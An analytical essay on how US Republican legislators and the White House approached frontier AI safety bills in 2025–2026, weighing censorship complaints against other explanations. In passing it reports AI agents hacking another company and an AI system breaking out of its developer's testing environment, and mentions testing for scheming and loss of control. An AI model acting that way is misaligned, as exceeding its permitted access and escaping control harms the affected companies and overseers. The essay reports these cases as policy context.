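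As passed, the RAISE Act required large developers to put safeguards in place before releasing a model that might cause mass injury or about $1 billion in damage, and it set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Technology companies lobbied hard against it in the final days, according to City & State (2025), which gave any Republican senator who wanted to vote no several reasons to do so. Another bill mentioned in the same article, the New York AI Act, was partly about discrimination in machine learning. It passed the Senate but died in the Assembly, where Democrats had a large majority, so bills on bias can evidently fail without conservative opposition.

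The Assembly also passed the RAISE Act on 12 June, though Open States' *S 6953* (2025) records the passage without a vote count. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws.

Illinois lawmakers voted on SB 315 after that order, so their vote helps test whether Republicans in the states had supported such bills only because Trump's disapproval had not yet affected them. In the Associated Press report *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, Levy (2026) describes "nearly unanimous support" for the bill and takes it as a sign that members of Trump's party would work with Democrats on AI. The bill borrows from California and New York and adds the compulsory audit that both states had dropped. Most Illinois Republicans therefore accepted a stricter duty than the one most Republicans in the California Assembly had declined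 to support.

### The Utah bill

Doug Fiefia, the former Google employee who had opposed the federal moratorium, tried to pass a frontier bill in a state his own party controlled. The bill would have required AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). Levy describes it as modelled on the California and New York laws.

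The Trump administration had been raising concerns with Fiefia for some time before it sent a one-sentence memo. In the memo, according to Levy, the White House said it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Fiefia told NPR (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*) that the White House also called the bill unfixable and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The memo included no explanation. The bill never reached a floor vote, and the session ended on 6 March.

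Bloomberg Government reported that Utah's legislators debated several AI bills that session and passed none. That seems too strong, because Levy later listed Utah among the states that required AI developers to embed data in images and other content so users can tell whether AI made them. If Levy is right, the legislature had not given up on AI rules altogether.

An unnamed White House official told NPR that the White House had never told a state it could not protect children, but did not comment on the memo. That statement is hard to reconcile with what happened to the bill, since child protection was half of it. The administration probably objected to the other half, the safety plans for advanced models. Trump's December order had exempted child safety laws, but not frontier AI laws, from the federal law his advisers were to draft.

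Nobody involved is reported to have mentioned censorship. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, gave NPR only the administration's usual argument against a "patchwork" of state laws. In its proposals to Congress, the administration asks for legislation to protect free speech, as Levy notes. But it lists free speech with children's safety and intellectual property as subjects the federal law should cover, which is not an objection to anything in Fiefia's bill.

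The omission proves little by itself, because a one-sentence memo leaves out almost every possible reason. The word "unfixable" is a bit more informative. If officials had feared that companies would use safety plans to justify political censorship, Fiefia could have fixed the bill by adding a sentence forbidding it. Cruz's staff had recommended guardrails of that kind for federal AI programmes. But no amendment could have met an objection to states regulating frontier developers at all.

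The Utah episode also does not fit very well with the claim that complaints about woke AI were a cover for opposing safety rules. Utah's Republican majority would have been a promising audience for such an excuse, but the White House evidently thought it could stop the bill without one. It did so by telling Republican legislators that a Republican president disliked the bill.

Complaints about "woke AI" could still have had an indirect effect by shaping the agenda cited in the memo. But the objections in Trump's December order to 50 different state regimes and to state laws that reach beyond state borders fit Fiefia's bill much better than its objection about bias.

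After the bill failed, Fiefia told Bloomberg Government that he expected the debate to return the following year, perhaps with a stronger bill. He supported a federal standard but said "Silencing states is not the answer". He argued that Congress was gridlocked and that he had constituents to protect. He did not mention AI companies mistreating conservatives in those comments, so he is not an example of a Republican who supported safety rules because of that complaint.

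### Why the votes and the outcomes point in different directions

Roll calls in New York and Illinois suggest that most Republican legislators don't object to frontier safety rules, although the laws enacted in Republican states suggest no interest in them. The difference comes largely from which party controls the legislature.

Republican legislators in New York and Illinois have little influence over whether a Democratic bill passes. Voting for one has almost no political downside, and it spares them attack ads accusing them of helping terrorists make bioweapons. A yes vote is therefore weak evidence that a member would have written the bill or would work to pass it.

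But Republican senators in New York would also have risked little by voting against the RAISE Act. If their voters had come to see AI safety laws as censorship, a senator could have pleased them by opposing the bill without affecting the result. At most five of the 22 did not vote for it. This is decent evidence that Republicans saw nothing to gain from attacking the bill, and hence that their voters had not come to see such laws as censorship. Legislators in the minority do oppose such bills when they want to. In California, most Assembly Republicans voted no or withheld their votes on a bill that was certain to pass.

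In a Republican state, the party's leaders decide whether a bill gets a vote. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Bloomberg Government that legislators push AI rules because they believe in them, and that the people at a "choke point", such as a governor or a speaker, then "get cowed and intimidated". Carson wants more regulation, so he has a reason to blame intimidation rather than a lack of support. Still, his description matches how Florida House Speaker Daniel Perez explained his own decision. Governor Ron DeSantis wanted AI protections covering children's use of chatbots and the use of people's likenesses. Perez would not advance them, and said Trump had made it clear that Washington should be in charge.

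Although DeSantis's proposals were not frontier rules, they are relevant because Perez openly gave deference to the president as his reason for blocking them. A bill blocked this way gets no roll call, so nobody can tell how many legislators would have supported it. Counting only recorded votes would overestimate Republican support by leaving out bills that Republican leaders block, while counting only enacted laws would underestimate it by treating one speaker's decision as the opinion of a whole caucus.

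The White House also had more leverage over Republican majorities. In Utah, its memo went to Republicans who could stop the bill and might want the president's endorsement later. The same memo to Republicans in the Illinois Senate would not have stopped the bill there, since Democrats could pass it without them. *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, lists pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah as one of the administration's three main tactics, along with federal preemption and the December order.

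MultiState reports that the order's threat to withhold broadband funds led lawmakers to hold back on AI bills even in Virginia, where Democrats controlled both chambers. Complaints about woke AI presumably had not won over Virginia's Democrats. If the funding threat was enough to slow them down, Republicans in other states may have hesitated for the same reason.

However, the national figures show no clear link between broadband money and enacting AI laws. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) found that states that had not enacted a new AI law by 1 July stood to receive more broadband money on average than states that had, $920.9 million against $742.2 million. But Brennen expected this gap to reverse once California, whose allocation is very large, enacted its first AI law of the year.

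### Republican states regulated chatbots instead

By July, most Republican-led states had enacted an AI law of some kind, although Bloomberg Government had reported in March that they were failing to advance AI legislation. Brennen counts 109 new AI laws in 29 states, down from 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025. About 61% of the states where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers had enacted at least one, compared with 69% of the states where Democrats did.

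Brennen found that sponsors from both parties backed 32% of the AI laws enacted in 2025 and 31% of those enacted in the first half of 2026. The share whose main sponsors came from both parties fell from 11% to 7%. These figures cover every kind of AI law, including narrow rules for health insurers, so they cannot show whether Republicans had become more or less willing to sponsor frontier bills. The evidence on frontier bills is limited to a few cases. SB 53's two sponsors were both Democrats, the RAISE Act had two Republican cosponsors, and Republicans led the bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee.

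The two parties converged on regulating chatbots. In 2026, eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products. Most of these laws require warnings that the chatbot is not human and address risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. But Brennen found only Illinois ready to enact a full law on frontier models, while Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protection. CSIS mentions a frontier bill in Michigan that would also require outside audits, but says it was not close to passing.

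Eight Republican state governments enacted chatbot laws, which regulate what an AI system may say. This is the reverse of what one would expect if fear of censorship were holding Republican legislators back, since those who saw every government rule on AI as a step towards censorship should have been warier of chatbot laws than of frontier laws.

A defender of the push claim could rightly reply that keeping a chatbot from encouraging a child to commit suicide has nothing to do with conservative opinions, and that conservatives have long accepted limits on what companies may show to children. The chatbot laws therefore do not disprove the narrow complaint, which is about political bias. But a defender who makes this reply accepts that Republicans can tell political speech apart from dangerous output, and if they can do that when the output concerns self-harm, they can presumably do it when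 the output concerns nerve agents.

The pattern has more ordinary explanations. The exemption for child safety let legislators regulate chatbots for children without opposing the White House. Parents also complain to their representatives about chatbots, but few complain about models that escape their developers' control. Some Republicans were willing to ignore Washington on a subject they cared about. State Senator Tracy Pennycuick, a Pennsylvania Republican who sponsored a bill on chatbots and self-harm, told NPR that she was only "mildly interested" in what the federal government was doing because it took too long.

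### The Texas law

Texas is the best place to check whether a legislature wrote complaints about censorship into AI regulation. Its Republican majority had already passed a law against social media censorship, and in 2025 it enacted a broad AI law, H.B. 149. If Texas had banned political bias in chatbots, that would have been good evidence that complaints about "woke AI" increased Republican support for AI regulation, at least for rules on content.

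Bloomberg Government's account of the law mentions no provision on political viewpoint. The provisions it describes require state agencies to tell residents when they are dealing with an AI system on a government website, ban collecting biometric identifiers (such as fingerprints or face scans) without consent, and restrict the use of AI to create sexual material involving children. The account is only a few sentences long and may omit a minor clause on viewpoint, but it suggests that political bias was not the law's main focus.

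Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who sponsored the law, gave a reason for avoiding frontier rules that was unrelated to speech. He told Bloomberg Government that Republican and Democratic states disagreed over whether to regulate "what AI could theoretically do" or the things that Texans "absolutely do not want" it to do. He said Texas had chosen the second approach and found it more effective.

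Capriglione's objection is substantial, and it is close to Cruz's complaint that catastrophic dangers are theoretical. Legislators can write a clear ban on a harm they have seen, but a duty to prepare for a harm nobody has seen depends on the company's own guesses about what might go wrong. The usual answer is that some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, are too severe to wait for a first example. This is a disagreement about evidence and foresight, and a Texan could take either side whatever they thought of woke AI.

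### The charge of left-wing money

Conservative opponents of the bills in Republican states found another way to connect AI safety with the left. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reported in April that two nonprofits, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, had promoted the bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee.

The article makes its case from funding, staff and timing:

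- Encode AI's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, a liberal billionaire, and several of its staff had worked for Democrats or left-leaning groups.
- Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker of Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and major Democratic donor. The project does not publish its own donors.
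- The groups hired the same law firm to lobby in Nebraska within days of each other in January, and spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there by mid-March. A Republican introduced the bill on 15 January.
- Encode AI gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign in January, days before he introduced his bill.

Encode AI's co-executive director, Adam Billen, replied that the group is nonpartisan and works with policymakers in both parties. The Examiner acknowledges that Encode has promoted Marsha Blackburn as well as the Democrat Pete Buttigieg. A spokesman for the Secure AI Project said it was proud to support legislators from both parties and attributed the legislators' interest to strong public support for AI safeguards. In their replies, neither group disputed the account of where the money came from.

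The factual part of the charge seems sound. The bills in the three states resemble one another, and the groups lobbied for all of them. CalMatters reported that Billen had also testified for California's SB 53. Republican legislators were therefore right if they suspected that a national campaign was promoting a version of a Democratic state's law.

The claim that the money bought the bills is weaker. Advocacy groups tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, and Fiefia had argued publicly for state AI regulation in 2025, well before the January donation. The amounts are also small compared with the $100 million that the industry's political committee alone had.

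Suspicion of the donors is different from the censorship complaint, although both present AI safety as a left-wing project. People who fear censorship worry about how a law would affect speech, and they can check the bill for this. No amendment will satisfy people who object to the donors behind a bill, because they could make the same objection to any bill backed by Omidyar's money, whatever its subject. The two objections could merge if critics claimed that left-wing donors wanted AI rules in order to control what chatbots say about politics.

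The Examiner does not make that claim. Its article warns conservative readers about AI safety bills in conservative states, but never mentions censorship, woke AI or biased chatbots. On the bills' merits, it reports that critics expect technical burdens, slower innovation and a patchwork of state rules. A writer who thought conservatives regarded safety plans as censorship would have had good reason to say so. One article is a small sample, but the omission suggests that by 2026 the complaint was not an obvious argument against this kind of bill, even for an outlet that wanted one.

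The donor charge may also explain some of the hostility that observers attribute to complaints about woke AI. A Republican legislator who hears that "the left" is behind AI safety may think of Google's pictures of the Founding Fathers, or of a lobbyist in Lincoln whose client takes money from Democratic donors. In either case, the legislator would vote the same way and could tell a reporter that the bill was a left-wing idea. Only a fuller explanation would show which mattered. In Utah, where a Republican president opposed a Republican bill, the White House did not give one.

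## Republican sponsors and opponents of federal frontier rules

Republicans in Washington have explained their positions more fully than the White House did in Utah, partly because several have written their own frontier bills. The table lists seven federal proposals with Republican backers. Celeste Maloy of Utah and two Democrats released an outline of another, the SAFE AI Act, in November 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

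| Proposal | Republican backers | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Josh Hawley | Make developers submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing before release |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (draft, March 2026) | Marsha Blackburn | Impose a duty of care on developers, order audits for political bias and set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced models |
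| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Erin Houchin | Require safety plans and outside audits every six months; block state laws on AI development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Obernolte, Franklin, Houchin | Require safety plans, yearly audits and incident reports; let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | Nathaniel Moran | Make developers keep a means of shutting down their models |
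| Stop Rogue AI Act (announced September 2026) | Mike Lawler | Have NIST write guidelines for controlling AI agents, which carry out tasks without constant supervision |
| Senate bill (under negotiation, September 2026) | John Thune, Ted Cruz | Make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them |

### What the sponsors proposed

Hawley's bill, introduced with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would bar companies from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in federal testing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it covers any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have to give the Energy Department their code, training data and model weights on request. The department would test for loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to infrastructure and "scheming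 behavior". Developers who refused would face steep daily fines.

Hawley said the risks from "Big Tech companies" were growing "unchecked and underreported" and threatened national security, civil liberties and labour protections. "Civil liberties" could include political censorship by a chatbot, but he did not make that argument. His bill shows that distrust of technology companies can lead a Republican to propose a strict frontier rule, but not that complaints about "woke AI" led him to do so.

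Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, offered a trade to opponents of state AI rules and safety advocates. The 269-page draft he released with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would stop states from regulating how companies build AI models and replace the state rules with federal duties. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that had trained a frontier model would have to publish a safety plan and disclose the risks they had assessed before each release. Licensed auditors would check their compliance twice a year, with full access to records, staff and systems, and violations could cost $1 million a day. The draft would also give CAISI a basis in law and $300 million over three years.

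The draft makes some allowance for the censorship complaint. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, describes its "free speech" section as a study of censorship and official pressure on AI companies, with recommendations for legislation. The draft also omits bias and discrimination. *A view from DC*, a column from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, called the omission unsurprising because the topic had become "anathema to Republican regulators", although the bipartisan House report of 2024 had mentioned it.

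Complaints about "woke AI" probably did change what a Republican could put in a federal AI bill. They changed the content policy but left the duties on catastrophic risk in place, roughly as the narrow reading predicts. Those duties were heavier than California's, which include no compulsory audit. It is less clear whether leaving out bias won the bill any extra Republican support. Obernolte had led the 2024 task force whose report discussed bias, so the subject had not kept him away from AI governance before.

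In July the draft was split up, and its safety rules became the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk much as California does. It excludes risk from information that people could already find in a similar form outside an AI model. An official would therefore struggle to treat a chatbot's opinions on vaccines or elections as a catastrophic risk.

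The bill's duties depend on a company's size. A company that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor each year to check that it followed the plan. A company that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the plan was good enough. The plan would pass if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, weighing each by its likelihood and size. On a simple reading, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $500 billion in damage would need expected benefits worth more than $500 million.

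Nobody can estimate either figure with much confidence, so the verifiers and the Commerce Department official who licensed them would have a lot of discretion. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

House Judiciary staff had warned against giving officials this kind of leverage, but Reps. Jay Obernolte, Franklin and Houchin still sponsored the bill. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Obernolte's office, includes statements from all three. Houchin cited an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and Franklin was pleased that the bill would spare smaller companies "unnecessary federal red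 tape". None of the three mentioned censorship. Three sponsors are a small sample, though, and Obernolte knows far more about AI than most of his colleagues.

Much of the opposition came from groups that wanted stronger rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the June draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its limits on states. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the FRONTIER Act would displace state laws immediately and permanently, while the safety audit market meant to replace them would take years to develop.

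### Political bias and loss of control in one bill

Sen. Marsha Blackburn's draft is the best evidence that a frontier safety measure and a remedy for "woke AI" can appear in the same bill. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from her office, summarises the draft. Under the heading "Protecting Conservatives", it lists provisions that would require outside audits to prevent AI systems from discriminating by political affiliation and write Trump's order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing into law. The draft also proposes an Energy Department programme to evaluate advanced systems for "loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries", and would give CAISI legal authority.

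Blackburn plainly did not regard testing for loss of control as disguised censorship. Her pairing of such tests with bias audits is weaker evidence that complaints about bias led her to favour the tests. Her office justified the audits by alleging a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures", but did not connect that pattern to loss of control. Her evaluation programme has the same name as Hawley's, although the summary of her draft does not mention a duty to submit models to it. The draft's broader duty would require developers to take reasonable steps to reduce harms from design features, according to Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026).

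The complaint could still have helped the safety provisions by attracting allies. A conservative who would not bother to support an Energy Department testing programme might support a package that also audited chatbots for bias against conservatives. Mike Davis's endorsement of the earlier outline is consistent with this. Davis, who had campaigned against the moratorium, praised the outline both for forcing technology companies to "build in real guardrails" and for resisting "blue-state speech policing", according to *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office.

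The audits would also create a danger that other conservatives had warned about. National Law Review asked who would conduct them and whether a future administration could turn enforcement against its opponents. A Democratic official who inherited the power to judge a chatbot's political fairness could use it in ways Blackburn would oppose. The same article, which discusses the earlier version, notes that the bill would displace state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Whether her bill would strengthen frontier rules overall therefore depends on how demanding the federal replacement for those laws is.

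Blackburn told the Daily Signal that Trump had asked her to introduce the framework. When the Daily Signal asked whether the White House supported it, a spokesperson mentioned only "productive conversations with legislators", according to Mitchell (2026) in *Blackburn Releases Framework for AI Rulebook*. Some supporters of light regulation criticized the draft despite its remedies for "woke AI". Omaar (2026), in *Blackburn's Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point*, called it a "mood board" for old grievances with Big Tech. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) warned that the draft's core provisions, such as its position on copyright, would do irreparable damage to American technological leadership.

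### The White House framework of March 2026

The White House released its own plan two days after Blackburn's. Fox News' exclusive preview, *White House unveils its first federal AI framework*, said in its first sentence that the plan "prevents censorship and protects free speech and children". Free speech is the fourth of seven subjects in the plan, *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which makes two recommendations on it. The plan recommends that Congress stop the federal government from coercing AI companies to change content "based on partisan or ideological agendas", and that it give Americans a way to seek redress when an agency tries to do so.

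Both recommendations treat the government as the likely censor, whereas Blackburn's audits treat the companies that way. The White House plan contains no bias audits of private models. Its free-speech remedy limits only officials, so it would also place no new legal duties on frontier developers.

The provisions that matter for frontier rules appear under other headings. Under innovation, the White House said Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and should rely on existing regulators and industry-led standards. Under preemption, it said states should not regulate AI development, because it is "inherently interstate" and affects foreign policy and national security, and should not penalise developers for what other people unlawfully do with their models. These limits would rule out much of what California and New York had enacted, and the White House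 did not defend any of them on free speech grounds.

One recommendation addresses dangerous capabilities by calling for national security agencies to have the technical skill to understand frontier models and to make plans to deal with any concerns, partly by consulting the developers. As in the AI Action Plan, the administration accepted that advanced models could be dangerous but did not ask Congress to regulate the companies that build them.

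The free-speech recommendations would provide roughly the guardrails that Cruz's staff wanted before any new AI regulation. But the White House asked for those guardrails together with light regulation, so it was not offering to accept frontier rules in exchange.

Republicans' main disagreements over the plan were also about issues other than censorship. A week after its release, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* identified children's safety, copyright and data centres as the sticking points.

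### September 2026

That summer, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging slower development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN.

On 13 September, Trump blamed warnings about AI safety on "a lot of negative forces", according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026). The next day he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Neither remark was about speech. The "negative forces" might include the left, but Trump did not identify them.

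Other Republicans reacted differently. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development" until government could catch up. Cruz wrote that he was working with Senate Majority Leader Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026).

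Cruz had called existential dangers "all theoretical" in 2024, and about a year before these talks his staff had argued that speech guardrails should come before any new AI regulation. His position had changed less than it seems, because he had always accepted that some risks were real, and his short list in 2026 leaves out loss of control. He may also have wanted to put the guardrails in the same bill. Still, he had done more than any other senator to connect AI safety with censorship, and he was now negotiating a frontier safety law.

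Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Obernolte and Trahan wanted to make some of the same practices compulsory. Trump probably would not have asked companies to hire outside auditors if he thought those auditors would act as censors. The accord suggests that he objected to legal compulsion rather than to safety practices as a whole.

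### The reasons leading Republicans gave

The next table lists what five powerful Republicans said or proposed. Johnson is Speaker of the House, Scalise is on his leadership team, and Sacks is a former White House AI adviser who remained a leading defender of light regulation. Some of the reasons in the table come from documents that the men signed or their staff wrote.

| Republican | Date | Stated reason | What the reason was against |
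|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | December 2025 | 50 different regimes; laws that "embed ideological bias"; state laws that reach beyond state borders | State AI laws |
| Donald Trump | March 2026 | "Fifty discordant" standards; barriers to innovation; American dominance | State rules on AI development and a new federal AI regulator |
| Donald Trump | September 2026 | "Whoever wins AI wins"; regulation could bankrupt the industry | Safety regulation and a slower pace |
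| Ted Cruz | Late 2025 | Federal AI programmes could curtail speech | Any new federal AI regulation until speech guardrails exist |
| Ted Cruz | September 2026 | None; he wanted a law on biological and nuclear threats | Nothing reported |
| Mike Johnson | September 2026 | "We will lose our edge to China"; Congress should not rush | A moratorium on AI development and hurried legislation |
| Steve Scalise | 2026 | None reported | State AI laws |
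| David Sacks | September 2026 | Worried companies can slow themselves down | Using Washington to slow their competitors |

Only Trump and Cruz raised censorship as an objection, both in 2025. Trump was arguing against state laws, and Cruz against federal rules. WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* reports that Scalise supports broad bans on state regulation, a position compatible with wanting strict federal rules or none. Johnson objected to a halt in development. He also said that AI had to be developed safely and that he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution".

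Stated reasons don't prove motives. Politicians choose arguments to suit their audience, and in September reporters were asking about a slowdown, so it was natural to reply about China and the pace of development. Someone who privately suspected that AI safety was a left-wing project might still have preferred to talk about China, because that argument also appeals to Democrats. The push claim could still be true in that case, but the table would contain no evidence for it. The table does count against the idea that censorship was the main public argument against federal frontier rules. It also counts against the cover claim, which requires politicians to have used censorship as a public excuse.

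### Other explanations for the opposition

Industry lobbying explains the emphasis on preemption better than fear of censorship does. A company that sells the same model everywhere would rather follow one set of rules than 50, whatever those rules require on speech. Lobbying also helps explain Cruz's draft bill of September 2025, which would have waived federal regulations for AI companies while they tested products. Bloomberg Government's *Cruz AI Bill Takes Shape With Light-Touch Policy Backed by Tech* (2025) reported that the bill reflected a push by leading technology companies. The industry could also spend money on elections through committees such as Leading the Future.

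But companies wanted different things. By September 2026 OpenAI was lobbying Congress for a national safety law, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Thune and Cruz, both senior Republicans, were close to proposing their bill with Klobuchar when disagreements with Anthropic held it up. Anthropic wanted the bill to require more disclosure, by making public disclosure of risks mandatory, and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions, according to Punchbowl reporting relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*.

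Pressure from investors might explain why Trump dismissed a request from the leaders of the big AI developers in September. Lobbying by those developers cannot explain it. Basu reports that Trump's allies in venture capital saw the safety warnings as a ploy by dominant companies to lock in favourable regulation. Cruz had made the same argument about regulatory capture in 2024. It gives Republicans who dislike Big Tech a reason to oppose safety rules even if they don't care about chatbots' politics.

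**Loyalty to Trump** explains why a Republican's position might depend on who proposes a rule. A member could accept outside auditors in Trump's accord and oppose them in Trahan's bill, even though the risk of the auditors censoring anyone would be the same. The name Blackburn chose for her bill suggests how much she valued Trump's approval. Johnson wanted to start with a meeting of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies. Any bill Congress passed would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, so even a Republican who felt no loyalty had a reason to wait for him.

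However, loyalty can explain only why other Republicans followed Trump, not why he took his position. If complaints about "woke AI" shaped his view, they could have influenced Republican votes through him even if they persuaded no legislators directly. His reported objections in September give little support to this possibility but do not rule it out.

Distrust of regulation is much older than the argument about chatbots. It explains why the White House opposed a new federal regulator but accepted tests, technical standards and voluntary audits. It also explains why Franklin was pleased that the FRONTIER Act would not cover most companies, and why critics attacked Blackburn's draft. Her draft included audits for bias against conservatives and a ban on federal purchases of "woke AI", which should have made it more attractive to opponents of regulation if fear of left-wing censorship were the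 main obstacle. Its free-market critics still thought it would regulate too much. Distrust of regulation explains less well why several Republicans proposed binding rules themselves.

Johnson and Trump objected most strongly to a slowdown because of rivalry with China. If the country with the best AI gains a lasting military and economic advantage, a pause that only Americans observe could be dangerous even if the warnings about AI are right. This is a good argument against a moratorium on development, but a weaker one against requiring companies to publish safety plans, which takes some staff time and need not delay research much.

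The administration's conduct also makes it doubtful that beating China always came first. According to Lau and colleagues, records that a Republican committee chairman released in November showed that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. The government had approved selling China equipment for training AI while the president cited the race with China as a reason not to regulate AI at home, although one can defend such sales as a way to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Johnson was more consistent, since he supported adding chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill.

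Each of these explanations accounts for something that complaints about "woke AI" do not, and several can be true of the same person. They would all have predicted much of the same opposition even if no chatbot had ever refused to praise Trump. The censorship complaint better explains three narrower facts: Obernolte's draft does not mention bias, it provides for a study of official pressure on AI companies, and Cruz demanded speech guardrails.

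### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will control Congress from January 2027. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 seats in the House. AI played some part in the result. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, although the question does not separate safety from electricity bills.

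Republican votes will still decide whether a frontier safety law passes. Wiblin gives the vote counts in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast episode that argues for such a law. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If every Democrat votes yes, a bill needs four Republican senators to reach Trump's desk, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override his veto.

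Finding four Republican senators to support federal frontier rules looks achievable, but finding 11 who would defy Trump is much harder. Wiblin names Hawley, Blackburn and John Kennedy of Louisiana as Republicans who have pushed for action on AI, though Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee in 2026. Thune and Cruz had negotiated their own bill, and a sponsor of one bill may well oppose another. In the House, Moran became a co-chair of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members from both parties.

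The FRONTIER Act may lose its main Republican author. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). After the election, Trahan began to rewrite the bill and considered going ahead without him. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would displace only state laws weaker than the federal standard. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. The reported changes concern state powers and the scope of safety duties, not political bias or speech.

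## Conservatives who fear losing control of AI

Republicans in Congress who want binding rules on AI have allies among conservative broadcasters, churches and think tanks. Debates about technology at earlier meetings of the National Conservatism Conference (NatCon), a gathering of the populist right, concerned censorship, economic concentration and American culture, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025). At the September 2025 meeting, speakers attacked the tech right over AI itself. WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI* contrasts Josh Hawley's speech there with an event later that day where Trump sat beside Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "until recently a pariah on the right".

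Some conservatives who warn about losing control of AI fear that it will escape all human control, while others fear that a few companies will use it to rule everyone else. Testing a model for deception or self-replication helps with the first danger but does little to limit corporate power. A conservative who fears only the companies may therefore have no strong view on frontier safety rules.

### Machines that replace people

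Steve Bannon fears AI itself. "We are summoning the demon," he told Jon Stokes, a software entrepreneur, in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*, and said nobody could reverse the process once it started. His reasons are partly religious. He believes that the Holy Spirit makes people the image of God, and that engineers who build a mind are claiming that power. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, told Salon (2025) that Bannon was speaking figuratively when he called technology billionaires the four horsemen of the apocalypse, but meant his talk of blasphemy more literally.

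In October 2025 Bannon joined the broadcaster Glenn Beck and many people on the left in signing a call for a ban on *superintelligence*, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at every mental task. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the signatories wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported it. Bannon's signature is better evidence than his rhetoric that he fears losing control of AI, because someone who worried only about jobs or monopoly would not need the condition about control.

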